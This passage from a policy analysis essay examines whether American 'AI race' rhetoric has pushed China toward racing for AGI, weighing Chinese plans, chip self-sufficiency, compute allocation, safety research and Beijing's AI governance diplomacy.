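The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities to 2030, is a better test because it appeared in March 2026, nearly eight months after the White House plan. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short expert responses from a Stanford project, reports that the new plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan. It mentions AGI once, encouraging "exploration of development pathways" toward it. The government's work report for 2026, which sets out the year's tasks, does not mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, one of the forum's editors, concludes that Beijing sees AGI as worth researching over the long term but not urgent enough for a one-year plan. So AI became far more important to Chinese planners over five years, but AGI did not become their main goal.

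Computing power is the most useful physical sign of a state push to build AGI. Any serious push by the American method would require the Chinese government to centralize it, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. The Five-Year Plan calls for a national network that pools computing power, and it raises the possibility of building very large clusters of AI chips. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains that the network sends work to data centers with spare capacity. This spreads scarce chips among many users, whereas a crash program would give most of them to one. The large clusters could later serve a single developer, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario of a Chinese national effort, but nobody has published evidence that they do so now.

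### Evidence that Beijing wants AGI

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, argues that Beijing is pursuing AI adoption and AGI together. On this view, useful products bring in money and political support for frontier research, so evidence that Beijing is pursuing one goal isn't evidence against the other.

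The article traces the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI) through Communist Party and government texts. The 2017 national AI plan listed theories of general AI among its research targets. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 that scientists should enter AI's uncharted zones, and returned to the subject in April 2025, after DeepSeek had released a model close to the frontier. In 2020 Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city published measures to promote AGI. Anhui province had a three-year plan for AGI, and Shanghai divided it into subfields. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

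This shows that Chinese institutions want to build more general AI and that some officials pay them to do it, but it is weaker evidence that they are in a hurry. The Jamestown article treats the AI+ initiative's interest in agents and foundation models as a commitment to AGI, although the initiative never uses the term. It also reads Xi's 2018 speech as presupposing AGI, while acknowledging that he did not mention it. By that standard, almost any ambitious AI policy would count as a commitment to AGI. Local officials also have an obvious reason to use a fashionable term when they offer subsidies.

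Translation adds to the disagreement. In the Jamestown article, Xi urges the Politburo in 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* translates what seems to be the same phrase as "take the lead and win advantages". The Chinese refers to getting in early, and the translator added "decisive". A reader of the first version could think that Xi had described a race with an end point.

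The Chinese term for AGI causes similar problems. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) examined hundreds of Chinese documents for CSET, a research center at Georgetown. They concluded that the term refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human intelligence, match it or exceed it. They therefore preferred the translation "general AI" and thought it unproductive to ask who will get to AGI first. The group wanted Washington to watch Chinese research much more closely, so it had no motive to make that research sound harmless.

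They also give the best reason not to rely on computing power as a sign. They describe work at about 30 Chinese organizations in three fields: machine learning, AI modeled on the brain, and devices that connect brains to computers. If one of the less familiar approaches worked, China might reach AGI without a giant data center. Some of its leading scientists doubt the American method. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing institute, is skeptical that ever larger language models will produce AGI, and he thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

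Hannas and colleagues published in July 2022, before ChatGPT, and mapped researchers rather than government decisions. Their study can establish that China had broad ambitions early, but not whether Beijing has since decided to try to achieve them before the United States does.

### Signs that would settle the dispute

Most of the evidence fits both readings, because a government would fund models, chips and research institutes whether it wanted AI in every factory or wanted to reach AGI first. The table shows how each side interprets the same facts and what new evidence would favor Jamestown's reading.

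| Fact | Chan's and Transformer's reading | Jamestown's reading | Evidence that would favor a race to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central plans | AGI is absent or a minor research topic | AGI is implied by work on agents and general models | A dated target for reaching AGI |
| Computing power | Spread among many users | The state builds the base for frontier models | Most new chips going to one project |
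| Companies' talk of AGI | The ambition of a few executives with modest budgets | Firms following the state's lead | State money for one firm's largest training runs |

Beijing's policy on foreign chips may be more revealing than any of these. A government that believed the next few months would decide the future would buy the best chips it could get while it built its own. If Bessent is right that China ordered few H200s because it wanted to make its own chips, Beijing gave up computing power in the short term to become more independent, which suits a long industrial contest much better than a short race.

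Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, which also suggests that China has not been racing, since a state in a winner-takes-all race would be unlikely to give its best work to its rival. This may be changing. In July, MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back* (2026) reported that China was moving toward keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users. MacCarthy thinks Chinese leaders fear that the United States could use such models to attack Chinese networks, just as American officials fear Chinese attacks on theirs. Closing the models would therefore also be a safeguard, and would not by itself show that China had started racing.

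On balance, Chan's account fits Beijing's known choices better than Jamestown's does. But Chinese leaders' private deliberations are much harder to study than the White House's, and a secret program would leave few of the signs listed in the table.

### Chip controls and the push for self-sufficiency

China does have what Chan calls a "Manhattan Project-like program", but it is for making chips. He says American policy twice kicked it "into high gear". The first Trump administration stopped Huawei from having its chips made in Taiwan and kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. The Biden administration then imposed the October 2022 controls and extended them a year later.

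Chinese-made chips accounted for 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90% or more before 2023. Chinese chipmakers now aim to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. This effort predates the US export controls. China founded its largest chipmaker in 2000, and in 2014 it announced a goal of leading every major part of the industry by 2030. Chan argues that the controls turned a long-standing industrial goal into an urgent national one. He also says they have slowed Chinese AI for now but may speed up Chinese chipmaking over the longer term.

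Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes that China's 2021 Five-Year Plan treated chips and AI as part of ordinary modernization, while the 2026 plan puts much more weight on security and on breaking "bottlenecks". American race language could not have caused this change by itself, because it doesn't stop chip shipments. Between the two plans, Washington imposed its broad chip controls, ChatGPT came out, and American talk of a race grew much louder, so comparing the plans can't show which of these changed the text.

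A later episode separates the effects of American words and American rules slightly better. In January 2026 the Trump administration loosened its rules on chip sales while still talking about winning the race. China kept pursuing self-sufficiency, and the plan it published two months later called for "extraordinary measures" to get around American controls. Beijing probably did this because it expected Washington to tighten the rules again, as it did in November, rather than because the hostile words outweighed the friendlier rule.

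Chinese state media also blame American actions more than American speech. In October, the Global Times article *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’* said that when China faces "tangible constraints" it will "inevitably" strengthen its own innovation. In December, another Global Times article, *What is the real variable in China-US ties in the AI era?*, said, "Containment has become a stimulus for China's development." Beijing wants the controls lifted and so has reason to tell Americans that the controls backfire, which would make these statements poor evidence without Chan's figures.

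China's chip program is only partly racing in the sense used here, because Beijing surely has two motives for it. It wants to keep the United States from getting further ahead, which is racing. It also wants to protect itself after a foreign government cut off its supply, and a country might build factories for that reason even if it had no interest in who leads in AI.

Chinese plans also use the language of a race. Martin Chorzempa, an economist writing in DigiChina's forum, notes that China's 2026 plan urges the country to "storm heavily fortified positions" and win the initiative in "fierce international competition". He finds it strikingly similar to the 2025 American AI plan in its aim of accelerating AI and in presenting AI as crucial to strategic competition. But China was using such language years earlier. In 2018 Xi described AI as a way to win the initiative in global technological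 competition, and Hannas and colleagues found the goal of a "first mover advantage" in the 2017 plan. American fears of losing an AI race to China date from that 2017 plan, so in the general contest for technological leadership, Chinese documents also influenced American rhetoric.

### What Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai

The best evidence that American words affected China is still a remark that Samm Sacks relayed to Transformer. In it, a Chinese participant in Shanghai complained that the White House plan made it harder to argue for safety guardrails.

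The mechanism is plausible because an official in Beijing who proposes a new test for AI models has to answer colleagues who fear falling behind, and those colleagues can quote the American plan. American officials have cited China in the same way. But the participant is unnamed, Sacks already doubted the rivalry framing, and someone speaking to an American guest may have had reasons to blame American language.

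The public record doesn't show that the work of China's safety advocates suffered, which suggests the American plan did not badly weaken them. According to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, China published its own plan for global AI governance three days after the American one, though officials must have written it earlier. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, which found that Chinese researchers were publishing about 60% more papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. Regulators' attention has also shifted from what AI systems may say to what they may do.

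These figures don't refute the participant. Safety research grew worldwide as AI agents became more capable, and it might have grown faster in China without the American plan. Researchers can also publish freely on a danger while officials who want a binding rule lose the argument. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported any safety test results with a release in the year Concordia examined. Nobody has produced the evidence that would settle the matter, which is a draft Chinese rule from before July 2025 that later lost a requirement, along with a record of someone citing the American plan as the reason.

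### Safety talks as a competitive tool

Daniel Remler, a CNAS fellow who coordinated AI policy in a State Department office from 2023 to 2025, argued in Foreign Affairs in November 2026 that China also competes through cooperation. According to a summary on the Arabic news site Arab 48, he considers the idea of separating safety talks from the wider rivalry attractive but imaginary. He says Beijing has joined international discussions of AI safety and used them to present American export controls as the main obstacle to cooperation. He also says it has offered developing countries a Chinese-led AI system without the technical and financial barriers of the American one.

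Remler begins with the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in October 2023. In it, China asked countries to give development and security equal attention and attacked unilateral measures that disrupt AI supply chains. The initiative looks like a response to the chip controls Washington had imposed a year earlier. Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives an account of the 2024 Geneva talks similar to Remler's, in which the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. This supports Remler, although he was in government at the time and both accounts may rely on the memories of the same American officials.

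The most ambitious part of this diplomacy is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it is based. The United States did not sign, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing (Salvemini, *Two Symphonies, One World*), which gave the organization early credibility with developing countries. By November it had 37 members. It offers them technology, training and a larger part in writing the rules, and China's draft export controls on its own AI models include a promise to help members build up their AI.

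In *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, Cronin warns that a country that gets its chips, cloud services, models and training from China will find it hard to switch away. An essay by the Beijing professor Di Dongsheng, *China's AI Strategy*, gives the warning some support. It recommends a "land-grabbing" approach to third countries, using subsidies and diplomatic pressure to win their markets "even at a loss if necessary". Di often talks with officials, but his essay is a scholar's proposal, not a statement of government policy.

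In the same essay, Di compares the American hope of superintelligence to a Daoist's search for immortality and expects the investment bubble around it to burst. He praises China for making money from AI in mines, ports and hospitals, and wants it to compete hard for customers. Someone with this view has no reason to race for superintelligence. If many Chinese officials agree with him, they will see American talk of such a race as a mistake they can exploit, and the talk will be less likely to push China into one.

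In its statements, Beijing expresses concern about AI and complains about the United States. At the launch of the new organization in July 2026, Xi said the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others", which is how Chinese officials usually refer to export controls. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes China's account of the September summit, which says the two countries can continue their dialogue and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI".

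State media interpreted the American debate about slowing down the same way. They attacked Dario Amodei's pacing proposal as self-serving, and Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. The October article in Global Times said that one-sided limits could be presented as "arms control", and cited a Department of Homeland Security order to remove DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies. But it also said both sides should accept "reciprocal constraints", and suggested starting with incident reports and tests for agents that exceed their permissions.

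Beijing's use of safety talks to attack export controls doesn't show that it is insincere about safety. American officials have also tried to hold safety talks while preserving an American lead, and few people take this as proof that they don't fear accidents. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects no good faith from Beijing and recommends narrow talks with maximum pressure. Remler also wants more pressure outside the talks. They may be right about Beijing, but Chinese commentators cite pressure on chips when they call safety a cover for containment, so more pressure is likely to make Beijing more suspicious of any limit that Washington proposes. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* found a more hopeful mood among Chinese specialists in May, when the two presidents agreed to hold talks.

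### How much of the prophecy has come true

The strongest version of the self-fulfilling claim is that American talk of a race draws Beijing into a race to superintelligence. The evidence so far is against it. After more than eight years of such talk, China's new five-year plan mentioned AGI only once, and cautiously. Ó hÉigeartaigh offered his claim as a warning, though, and it could still come true. Chinese leaders might take AGI more seriously if American systems began to do most AI research by themselves, but they would then be reacting to those systems at least as much as to the rhetoric.

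The claim is better supported if it covers American conduct as well as language. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an essay for the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, Edemilson Paraná (2026) describes a technological security dilemma. American restrictions and acceleration strengthen China's push for self-reliance, and Chinese advances then strengthen the American case for further restrictions and acceleration. Chan's evidence supports the part about restrictions. Paraná adds that race narratives can be "performative", meaning they help create what they describe, because each side assumes that any restraint will let the other move ahead. He does not identify any Chinese decision that language alone produced.

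American race language has probably had its largest effect on Beijing's attitude toward mutual limits, because talk of dominance feeds the suspicion that American proposals to slow down are meant to keep China second. The chip controls also make that suspicion credible, and a country that is behind has its own reason to refuse limits. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, compares this to nuclear weapons, where China appears to be building toward parity before it will negotiate. If Washington dropped the word "race" but kept the controls, Beijing would probably still build its own chips and distrust an American proposal to slow down. Washington would learn more about Chinese intentions by offering a limit that left China room to catch up, even if it kept using the word, than anyone has learned from either side's speeches.
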